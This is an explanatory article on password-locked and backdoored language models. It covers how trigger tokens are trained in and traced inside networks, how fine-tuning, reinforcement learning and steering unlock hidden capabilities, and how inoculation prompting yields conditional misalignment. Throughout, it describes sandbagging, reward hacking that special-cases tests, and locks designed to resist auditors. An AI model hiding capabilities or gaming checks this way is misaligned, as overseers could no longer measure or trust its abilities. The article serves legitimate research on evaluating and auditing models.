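# Password-locking a language model's behaviour behind a trigger token

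## What it means to lock a behaviour behind a token

Password-locking is a way of training a language model to show some behaviour only when a particular string, the password, is in its input. For example, a model might solve a maths problem when the password is present and fail it otherwise, with the same weights in both cases. Another might give reckless financial advice with the password and sensible advice without it. The password can be a phrase or a single token, the smallest unit of text that a language model handles. A token that switches on a trained behaviour is a trigger token, and the behaviour's trained dependence on the trigger is a lock. The locked behaviour remains in the weights even when the password is absent.

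Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, while rarer words are split into several. The Latin phrase *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*, a trigger in one family of models described below, is nine tokens long. In the post *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues chose the letter string *dziew* as a password. It is one token in every model they tested. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that the network looks up whenever the token occurs and uses as the starting point for everything it computes from that token. In a typical model with eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers.

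A chat model's input usually opens with a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The system prompt is a natural place for a trigger. Developers usually install a trigger by supervised fine-tuning. They take a finished model, show it pairs of prompts and wanted responses, and adjust the weights to make each response more probable after its prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, the full paper that followed the post, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) count only the response's tokens towards the training error, so the model learns to react to the trigger without learning to write it.

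Most people who train large models do not adjust all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small add-on, so that the model computes with W + s·BA, where B is a tall thin matrix, A is a short wide one and s is a fixed scale. At rank 32, the setting that Dymkiewicz and colleagues use, the add-on is enough to install a lock, although for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it has only about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

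Security researchers call this arrangement a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model produce an output the attacker chose. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) recounts how work on backdoors began with image classifiers in 2017 and moved on to language models, where Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that deliberately planted triggers can survive standard safety training. A lock uses the same mechanism as a backdoor, so findings about backdoors bear directly on locks. The two differ in who chose the trigger and whether the people running the model know about it.

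### Why keep the behaviour at all

A trainer may lock a behaviour behind a password instead of removing it because some purposes require a hidden behaviour. For example, a laboratory may want to know whether its tests can uncover an ability that a model does not show. Nobody knows what there is to find in an ordinary model, but an evaluator can test a locked model without the password and compare the result with the true level of ability, which the password reveals. Researchers built the password-locked models of 2024 for this kind of check.

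A more common problem is training data that shows good and bad behaviour in the same example. One user in the training data of Dymkiewicz and colleagues has $5,000 set aside for emergencies and asks whether to leave it in a savings account. The response recommends leveraged funds in fluent technical vocabulary. Suppose the trainer wants the model to learn the vocabulary (the desired trait) but not the recklessness (the undesired trait). This response is a mixed example because it shows both traits. A clean example would recommend an insured account in the same vocabulary. When most of the data are mixed, deleting the mixed examples also deletes most of the demonstrations of the desired trait.

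Training on only the clean examples weakens some traits more than others. In the financial case, Dymkiewicz and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a clean subset of 250 examples. It scored 34.2 out of 100 for technical vocabulary, compared with 48.9 before any fine-tuning and 83.1 for a model trained on twenty times as many clean examples. Repeating the 250 examples until training was as long as in the other runs raised the score to 73.0, but 287 of 600 responses were then excluded by a validity check as too corrupted to grade. When the desired trait was answering in French, the same small subset did nearly as well as the full clean set, scoring 63.8 against 67.1. Filtering is therefore sometimes adequate, and the case for conditioning is strongest when the desired trait takes many examples to learn.

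Keeping the mixed examples is a poor alternative, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can produce broadly harmful behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After ordinary fine-tuning on mixed financial advice alone, 81.0% of the model's coherent answers to 48 general questions were harmful, up from 3.3%.

Some knowledge has both legitimate and dangerous uses, and removing it from a model also takes it away from people with good reason to ask. In their survey of related work, Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe a method by Lee, Han and Yun that ties hazardous knowledge to a privileged token. The model answers hazardous questions when the token is present and refuses them otherwise, so a provider could serve one model to everybody and reserve the token for authorised users.

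These purposes place different requirements on a lock. If a little extra training opens a lock, that is a useful result for someone who studies evaluation methods, but a failure for a provider who relies on the lock to keep dangerous knowledge from the public.

### How one token can steer a whole answer

A single token among several hundred can control an entire answer because of how a transformer, the architecture behind these models, moves information between positions. For every position in the text, the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions through several parallel units called heads, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes the updated vector and adds its output. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the only one with access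 to the whole input. A trigger near the start is therefore available to every later position, including those of the answer as the model writes it. The answer's earlier words also influence later ones, so once the first few are in French, the model is likely to continue in French with or without the trigger.

The most detailed look at a trigger inside a network comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted harmless triggers in the models' pre-training text. Three Latin words in the middle of English prose were followed by a switch to French, and a different Latin phrase was followed by a switch to German. There were 25,600 such samples for each language.

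Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter version, where it succeeds 98.9% of the time. They mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on a triggered text and saved its internal activations, then ran it again with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, so that the output stayed English. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one component's saved activation pasted back in. The further this moves the output towards French, the more that component matters.

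Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's signal follows a path with three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads gather information from the nine trigger tokens into the last position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then travels through the middle layers, where simple classifiers trained to tell French from English label it as English. The MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer stops the switch to French, though it can also damage the model's ordinary output. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's own French-English direction, but they add that this direction is poorly defined at those depths. The evidence that the signal exists and causes the switch is therefore stronger than the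 evidence about its geometry.

The trigger also usually works when its three words are reordered. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, while full reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries cut the share of prompts for which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%.

In the second circuit study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trigger forms its own circuit. In models of one, eight and 24 billion parameters, they compared the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most for output language in ordinary text. Three to six of the ten heads were the same. As a share of all the distinct heads in the two lists, the overlap was 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Switching off the shared heads clearly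 hurt German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the amount of French the models had seen. The trigger seems at least partly to redirect abilities the model already had.

Detecting a trigger and responding to it can also depend on different parts of a model. Antoun and colleagues broke the activations of the same models into many small components. Some components in the attention layers identified triggered text perfectly, but removing them did not stop the switch to French. Removing a few components of the residual stream cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%. An auditor who finds the components that detect a password therefore may not be able to disable the locked behaviour by removing them.

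The Gaperon results concern a trigger phrase of several tokens, planted during pre-training. Kulumba and colleagues warn that single-token triggers, and triggers that come from fine-tuning, may produce quite different circuits. Most other locks studied are of those kinds, so the Gaperon results show one way a trigger can work, but these locks may work differently.

### What the training data settle and what they leave open

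Whatever the circuit, the trainer controls it only through examples. Write x for a request, t for the context (trigger present or absent) and y for the response. Fine-tuning minimises

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x, t),

where θ stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over the training examples. A combination of request and context that never occurs in training contributes no term to the sum. The examples define a response for the combinations they contain. For all the others, the model's behaviour is extrapolation.

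Dymkiewicz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. Every response in a dataset is in French and in capital letters. For example, when a user asks for a haiku about summer, the response opens "LE SOLEIL D'ÉTÉ RÉCHAUFFE TOUT". The trainer wants the French (the desired trait) but not the capitals (the undesired trait). Filtering the data can't separate the two, because every example has both. The trainer therefore adds the system prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS" to every training example, and leaves it out when the model is in use. An instruction that asks for the undesired trait only during training is called an inoculation prompt. The trainer hopes the model will tie the capitals to the instruction and keep the French without it.

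At least three rules fit such data equally well:

- Write French capitals always.
- Write French always, and capitals only when the instruction is there.
- Write French capitals when the instruction is there, and otherwise answer as before fine-tuning, in lower-case English.

The trainer wants the model to learn the second rule. All three rules give the same training error, since they differ only where there are no examples. The second is favoured because the model already writes capitals when asked, so it has little to learn about capitals from examples that include the instruction, but the instruction doesn't account for the French. However, the French also appears only alongside the instruction, so it may become partly tied to the instruction.

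Contrasting examples supply part of what is missing. The table shows the number of training examples in each combination, using the sizes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues' French experiment. All the responses are in French.

| System prompt | One prompt on everything: capitals | One prompt on everything: ordinary case | Contrast added: capitals | Contrast added: ordinary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
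| Asks for capitals | 5,000 | none | 3,750 | none |
| Anything else, or no prompt | none | none | none | 1,250 |

If every training example has the same prompt, the bottom row is empty, and that row covers the conditions in which the model will be used. The 1,250 clean examples (250 distinct ones, repeated) contradict both unwanted rules because they show French without the instruction and in ordinary case.

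Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested both versions on a seven-billion-parameter model, scoring it from 0 to 100 under a plain helpful-assistant prompt. With the same prompt on every example, the model scored 9.1 for capitals and 53.3 for French. With contrast added, it scored 4.7 for capitals and 71.2 for French. A model trained only on clean examples scored 67.1 for French, so some of the French in the first version may have become tied to the instruction.

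The top-right cell of the table is empty in both versions. Dilution means filling it with clean responses, which are in ordinary-case French despite the request for capitals. This weakens the trigger itself, because the instruction becomes a less reliable sign of capitals.

The bottom row also covers many combinations, because "anything else" includes every system prompt that anyone might write, and the trainer can only sample from them. The clean examples in the French experiment came with prompts as different as "Please act as a supportive assistant", an order to use lowercase letters only, and a statement about where snow leopards live. The model's behaviour under a prompt unlike any of these again depends on how it extrapolates.

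A password adds another dimension to the table. In the design that Dymkiewicz and colleagues use, the mixed examples carry both the instruction and the correct password. The clean examples carry either the instruction or an ordinary prompt, with a wrong password or none. The correct password never appears with an ordinary prompt, so the training data doesn't determine whether the password alone should bring out the capitals.

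## The password-locked models of 2024 and how quickly fine-tuning unlocked them

AI companies decide how to release a model partly by measuring its dangerous capabilities. A low score can mean that the model lacks a capability or that evaluators failed to elicit it. The most worrying cause of such a failure is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used password-locked models to test how well fine-tuning can overcome sandbagging.

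Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory that led the study, had tried the idea on a small scale in 2023 with models that added single-digit numbers. The models learned to add two to six numbers correctly with or without the password, but seven to ten numbers only with it. Without the password, their worked answers to the longer sums left out the later numbers. Reinforcement learning without the password barely improved the long sums in any of the four models. Redwood expected that fine-tuning on good answers would remove such a lock very quickly, but did not test this.

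### Building the lock

In the 2024 study, the training set had two halves:

D_lock = {(x, y) | x ~ 𝒟, y ~ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) | x ~ 𝒟, y ~ π_strong(x)}

Here x is a problem from a collection 𝒟, such as competition mathematics, and y is the answer that the model learns to give. A policy π is any source of answers. In the first half, the problem has no password and the answer comes from a weak policy. In the second half, the password, pwd, appears before and after the problem, and the answer comes from a strong policy. Both halves use the same problems, so only the password indicates which kind of answer to give.

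The weak answers came from a much less capable model. For three of the four main tasks, the strong answers came from the base model that Greenblatt and colleagues then locked, in some cases after extra training on the task. The locked model was therefore certainly able to produce answers of that quality.

| Task | Model they locked | Source of weak answers | Source of strong answers | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
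| Writing code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Same base model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions | 3,837 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Same base model | 12,500 |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Same base model, after fine-tuning and preference training | 3,726 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct answers | 15,439 |

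The small models often made no real attempt at a task, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to imitate the strong policy. After that, the small models still did badly, but they produced recognisable attempts, which the locked models learned to copy.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and other passwords gave almost the same results. Only 20% of the weak examples had no password. The other 80% had a wrong one, from a list of 40 strings that included chess openings, fragments of web pages and "Swordfish are the best fish." Each problem supplied one weak and one strong answer in every pass through the data, so half of the examples had the right password, 40% a wrong one and 10% none.

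Greenblatt and colleagues do not say why they included wrong passwords, but there is a good reason to. If every weak example were a bare problem, the rule "answer well when any extra sentence accompanies the problem" would fit the data as well as the intended rule. An evaluator could then unlock the model with almost any sentence. Weak examples with wrong passwords contradict this looser rule. One wrong password, "Be careful when reading these questions.", is close in meaning to the real one, so the model has to rely on the wording.

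A test on the MATH model fits this explanation. The researchers tried parts of the password, versions with typos or in capitals, paraphrases, wrong passwords from the training list, and two simple jailbreaks. Only strings very close to the password raised the share of correct answers. Prompts with up to ten solved problems did not raise it either. Because wrong passwords were included throughout this model's training, the test can't show how much they contributed to the result.

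### How few demonstrations opened it

Fine-tuning easily unlocked the same models. Greenblatt and colleagues trained them on good answers to problems presented without the password. For code and mathematics, these answers came from GPT-4. The researchers mostly avoided using answers from the strong policy, because a real evaluator would not have access to it.

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the paper, Krasheninnikov (2024) said MATH took eight examples; MMLU took a few hundred.

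These counts refer to distinct examples, and the researchers trained the models on each one many times. With eight demonstrations, they tried 32, 64 and 128 passes through the data and reported the setting with the best test score. The result therefore shows how little information is needed to unlock a model, but it took more training than "eight examples" suggests. An evaluator would also need some way to decide when to stop training.

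The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such tests. On the code-explanation task, training on good reference answers still left the model well below its performance with the password. Training on the strong policy's answers nearly closed that gap, probably because they were easier for the model to imitate.

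Training on a few more answers from the weak policy also raised performance slightly on two of the four tasks. The researchers treat this effect as spurious, but it suggests that further training can weaken a lock even when none of the new examples are good.

### How far unlocking spreads

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the locked tasks. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area and tested them on the others. On MATH, training on algebra, geometry or number problems alone unlocked the other two areas as effectively as training on all three. Training on one difficulty level also unlocked the others. Results varied more between subjects on MMLU. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either raised performance on both.

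The researchers then gave each area its own password and trained the model to answer badly when given the password for a different area. Unlocking one area still unlocked the others about as well as before, so an evaluator would not have to unlock each one separately. The separate passwords also made the locks work less well, as the models did better without the right password and worse with it, especially when the areas were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty.

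Like unlocking, locking can extend to related tasks that were not used in training. Models trained without locking examples from one subject were still locked on that subject, and unlocking them took about as many demonstrations as unlocking models trained with those examples.

This spread has limits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested larger locked models in a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team trained Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless a password was present. One locked model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and its password was a string of reserved special tokens at the very start of the input. The team chose these tokens because they had no meaning and no role in the original training, so they seemed likely to leave fewer traces. The other model, Oak, underperformed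 only on hacking challenges. Its trigger was an indent of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

A single correct demonstration of the locked task fully restored both models, but demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not underperforming did not work. This is compatible with the 2024 results, in which the demonstrations always came from a locked task. However, an evaluator who uses convenient examples from other tasks may leave a narrow lock in place.

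Unlocking a model was also easier than recognising that it had a lock. The blue team received five models, two of them locked, and at first judged only one correctly. It named Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. Once the team could fine-tune the models, it saw Cedar improve sharply after one example and changed its mind. But fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement is weak evidence of a lock, and the team still judged only two of the five correctly.

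### Unlocking without good answers

For some tasks, people can recognise a good answer but not write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers. In one method, expert iteration, they collected 640 answers per round, fine-tuned the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. In another, iterated DPO, they spent 12 rounds having the model write two answers to each of 1,100 problems and training it to prefer the better one.

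Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks when the weak answers came from Pythia-1B. They did worse on MATH because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution. Krasheninnikov reports that reinforcement learning unlocked MATH fairly well when the weak answers came from the larger Pythia-7B. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model had learned to produce random tokens.

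The cause is a lack of exploration, because reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more likely only after the model has produced it. The same problem probably explains the 2023 results on long sums, where the locked models always left out some of the numbers and so almost never reached the right total. A few mediocre demonstrations can help. Reinforcement learning worked much better when the researchers first fine-tuned a locked model on 16 answers from a moderately better model.

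### Why a few examples are enough

A model learning mathematics from scratch needs many examples, because each contributes only a small part of the skill. A locked model already has the skill and gives good answers a high probability when it sees the password, so fine-tuning only has to change which of two existing behaviours appears without the password. A long worked solution contains hundreds of tokens, and most of them favour the stronger behaviour. A multiple-choice answer contains about one token of information, which is Krasheninnikov's explanation for why MMLU took more examples.

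Later work found a simple structure inside locked models that fits this account. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. At each layer, they took the average activation when the model answered honestly, subtracted the average when it underperformed, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction v. They then replaced each activation h with

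h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

where t\* is the average position along v in honest answers. The operation removes whatever h contains along v, writes in the honest value and leaves the rest alone. Applied at five well-chosen layers, it recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy, with no change to the weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%.

In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position along v was −28 without the password and +68 with it. When Le and colleagues gradually moved the position from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low until a threshold about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, which is 29% of the way, recovered 34% of the difference on average, but the result varied widely between runs.

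This shows that a small internal change can open a plain lock, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning makes the same change. The method also needs some honest answers to measure, and these usually came from using the password, whereas fine-tuning can use good answers from any source. In a test on hazardous knowledge, a few recordings of the unlocked model answering harmless science questions recovered about 90% of the difference, while a version of the method that never used the password recovered about 28%.

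The way a trainer installs the lock also affects how many examples are needed to remove it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters and single-token passwords, to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the task first and were locked later by fine-tuning. Locks installed by fine-tuning were also harder to remove when the trainer used more data to install them. All of the models still unlocked with a fairly small number of examples, but small models on a toy task provide limited evidence about what would happen if someone locked a large model during pre-training.

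### A harder lock

In *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried to make a password-locked model harder to unlock. They added circuit-breaking, a technique that Zou and colleagues had introduced in 2024.

Ordinary locking trains only the model's output. Circuit-breaking also trains its internal activations to differ when the password is absent (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026). The usual form, representation rerouting, pushes activations away from their earlier values on prompts without the password and keeps them close to those values on prompts with it. This is meant to stop an evaluator from restoring the capability by nudging the output.

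Hofstätter and colleagues tried three kinds of elicitation: prompting, steering and fine-tuning. Prompting included giving worked examples and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Steering added a fixed vector to the model's activations. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting and fine-tuning recovered the capability from both the plain and the circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On coding problems, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken models, either on correct solutions or on examples that discouraged refusals. The researchers recommended that evaluators fine-tune whenever they can.

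Prompting opened even the plain locks in this study, although solved examples had not opened the MATH lock of 2024. The tasks and training differed, and the wrong passwords used in 2024 may partly explain the different results. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that such results depend on how well the model was locked as well as on the strength of the elicitation method. A prompt's success against one lock is therefore a poor guide to its success against another.

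Le and colleagues have since revised the finding on steering. They applied their method to the plain locked models Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two versions of Mistral-7B and 44% in Gemma-2-9B. They argue that steering had failed because adding a vector moves the activation without setting it to its value in the unlocked model, and may leave it short of the threshold.

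Circuit-breaking stopped their method. When they rebuilt the circuit-broken lock, the method made accuracy slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. This conflicts with *The Elicitation Game*, in which fine-tuning worked. Differences in how the two teams trained their locks, or in how much they fine-tuned afterwards, could explain the conflict. The claim that fine-tuning opens a lock is currently very well supported for plain password locks but uncertain for circuit-broken ones.

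The capability survived in the reconstructed model. With the password, the model's accuracy was within four percentage points of the original, and removing the weights that circuit-breaking had added restored the plain lock. Le and colleagues suggest that the rerouting happens again on every pass through the network and so undoes any fixed correction made earlier in the pass.

When they tested the released circuit-broken model by checking only which answer letter it preferred, their method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance. But much of the text was incoherent when they let the model write freely, and the recovery fell to 35% once they counted only coherent answers. An evaluator who looks only at answer letters could therefore conclude that a lock is open when the model still can't do useful work.

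Researchers are still building locks that are harder to train away. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses an ordinary password lock as a reference because its password restores the original model's performance almost perfectly. The paper's hardest case is a model meant to resist elicitation by training as strongly as possible. For this it adopts a design by Ward, which uses a classifier to separate easy tasks from hard ones and a separate detector to look for the password.

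### From planted locks to models that hold back on their own

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to learn about models that might underperform without having been trained to. Their results bear on this by showing that a model can look much weaker under ordinary prompting than it is, and that a little fine-tuning can reveal the difference. In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt call this a good reason to think elicitation is relatively easy for current kinds of language model, provided the good answer is salient to the model, as it probably would be for one that was deliberately holding back. They also expect that about 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the performance gap in such a model, for a set of tasks as narrow as MATH.

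A lock that researchers train into a model could be easier to remove than underperformance that arises without such training. The locked models had seen many examples of good answers during training, always with the password. A model that underperforms without being trained to may never have seen such answers and may have to work them out. Its underperformance could also depend on context in more complicated ways than whether a string is present. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their own success with single demonstrations. However, Roger and Greenblatt note that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so future models might be easier to unlock.

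Their larger worry is a model that is trying to hide a capability. Nobody controlled how the locked models generalised from the demonstrations, and the unlocking happened to spread widely. But an adversarial model might influence what it learns, for example by improving only on the exact tasks demonstrated. It might also defeat reinforcement learning by never producing the good behaviour, leaving nothing to reward. Roger and Greenblatt therefore think their reinforcement-learning results may be considerably too optimistic for such a model.

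Le and colleagues provide some evidence on underperformance without a planted password, although they too trained their models to underperform. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, and they varied the wording so that no single phrase served as a trigger. Accuracy was 85% without the suggestion and 4% with it. Their method recovered 99% of the difference, so the simple internal switch is not limited to password locks. When they trained a variant to write free text instead of choosing a letter, the method failed in three of four runs. The direction that controlled underperformance also depended on its cause. A direction measured in a model prompted to do badly recovered almost nothing in a password-locked model. Someone who can find a planted lock may therefore not know where to look in a model that underperforms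 for another reason.

If an elicitation method fails on a password-locked model, evaluators have good reason not to rely on it, because the model certainly had the capability. Success is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the method works against a lock that was not designed to resist it. Roger and Greenblatt also say that their results are little evidence about a company that wants to deceive its auditors, because such a company could probably rig the fine-tuning test as well.

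## Training under one fixed prompt, and why the behaviour still appears without it

The password-locked models of 2024 learned from contrast, since they saw the same problems with the right password, with wrong ones and with none. Inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers published in October 2025, had no such contrast in its original form. Every training example carried the same request for the undesired trait. The researchers were not trying to build a lock, but a model that shows a trait only under its training prompt has one, with an ordinary sentence as the trigger. Other sentences often trigger the trait too.

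### Asking for the trait in advance

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 of these answers. In one run, every example had the system prompt "You always speak in all-caps." In another, the prompt was "You always respond in Spanish." A third run used a plain helpful-assistant prompt.

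Under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", the model from the capitals run answered in ordinary-case Spanish every time. The model from the Spanish run answered in English capitals 35% of the time, and 75% once the researchers added "Be concise." to the prompt. The third model, which had learned the two traits together, showed either one alone in at most 3% of its responses. Inoculation therefore separated the traits, but adding two words to the test prompt could change how often the desired trait appeared.

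The same researchers also used the method against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." on every example. Without that prompt, the model almost never gave harmful answers to general questions, although it still wrote insecure code. The same prompt also worked on a dataset of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. It worked again on a dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on that dataset also causes some emergent misalignment.

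Wichers and colleagues studied code that passes the given test without solving the problem. Asked for a number's smallest prime divisor and shown a test that uses the number 10, a model might write a function that always returns 2. According to Anthropic, whose fellows programme produced the study, models fine-tuned on such answers learn to cheat on tests. If an instruction to cheat precedes every training example, the model writes a general solution once the instruction is removed. Mallen, who worked on the study, says the best results needed quite specific instructions, such as one asking for code that works on the provided test and fails on everything else.

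Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how surprising the training data are. Fine-tuning pushes up the score of each token in a response in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a Spanish token has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.9 under "You always speak in Spanish." The Spanish prompt reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the weights to change in a way that would produce Spanish everywhere.

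Wichers's team started from a different theory, that the instruction makes misbehaviour a form of obedience, so the model stays obedient. In the forum discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project rejects that theory. They say the prompt makes the model behave worse than the examples in the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a reward-hacking character. This is close to Tan and colleagues' explanation.

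Two of their experiments support it. In the insecure-code experiment, two prompts that described the bad behaviour prevented emergent misalignment, while a meaningless marker did not. Nor did a sentence that closely resembled one of the working prompts but left out the behaviour. In the other, they first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice." and Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too, so the Alice prompt worked only after the model had learned to associate it with German. This is a demanding test, though, because the two prompts differ by a single word.

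Inoculation can also stop a model from learning a lock. Tan and colleagues combined 6,000 insecure coding answers, whose requests contained a trigger string, with 6,000 secure answers, whose requests did not. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data produced a model that was misaligned only when the string was present. They then added a system prompt to the training data saying that the assistant was evil only when an unusual token appeared. When the resulting model was tested without that prompt, the trigger string had little effect. The trainer didn't need to know what the string was or which examples contained it. A developer who describes a password in a system prompt during training and later removes the prompt may therefore find that the password has little effect.

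### Use in production training

The best-known practical use of inoculation comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who in November 2025 studied models that had learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation cut the resulting emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun to use it in production training of Claude.

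Reinforcement learning differs from the fine-tuning experiments in ways that probably help inoculation work. The model trains on-policy, meaning on responses it has just written, and it writes them under the inoculation prompt. Most of the fine-tuning experiments are off-policy, because the responses come from another source. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. When the team rewrote finished episodes to include a prompt that permitted hacking, then fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools over many steps.

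Mallen also points out that general inoculation prompts worked well in Anthropic's on-policy training, while Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones for fine-tuning. This matters because a developer can write a specific prompt only if they already know how the model will misbehave.

The measured benefit also depends on the tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues evaluated their models without the training prompt, so the reduction of 75% to 90% describes the locked state. That figure may not hold in other kinds of test. When they gave models that had learned to hack rewards further safety training based on human feedback about chat-like requests, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic ones.

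Suppressing a trait can also fail to teach the model a useful alternative. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims, using questions about greatest common divisors. Inoculated models rarely corrected the false claim with the right answer. This would make sense if every training example contained the instruction, because the model would never see a good response without it.

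### The prompts that bring it back

Tan and colleagues noticed early on that prompts not used in training could also trigger the behaviour. Their inoculated insecure-code models behaved well with no system prompt, but "You are evil." easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code." and even "You write secure code." also did so to some degree, although neither had appeared in training or asked for broadly harmful behaviour.

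Dubiński and colleagues followed this up with eight GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the same malicious-assistant sentence. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, under a range of system prompts. The models gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and other harmless prompts. The rate was especially high when the prompt encouraged the model to offend politically correct people. Across all the prompts, it reached 31%. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code stayed aligned under the harmless prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the misaligned answers.

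The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when something in the prompt resembles its training. This misbehaviour is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a dataset with 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 harmless examples. Each of the 90 questions asked for a distinctive answer format. The researchers trained ten models under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", then asked each one for its name in the same format.

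With no system prompt, four of the ten models never gave the name Hitler and three gave it at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. The researchers left out one model in which inoculation had failed. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates, although it forbids what the training prompt requests.

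The control models, which were trained without inoculation, gave the name Hitler 69% of the time when told to be funny and never under the inoculation prompt. Inoculation therefore created the strong response to its own prompt, but the joke prompt already had its effect, and inoculation failed to remove it reliably. The distinction hardly matters to someone deploying the model, because the behaviour comes back either way. But it makes this result weaker evidence than the insecure-code experiment that inoculation itself turned all these prompts into triggers.

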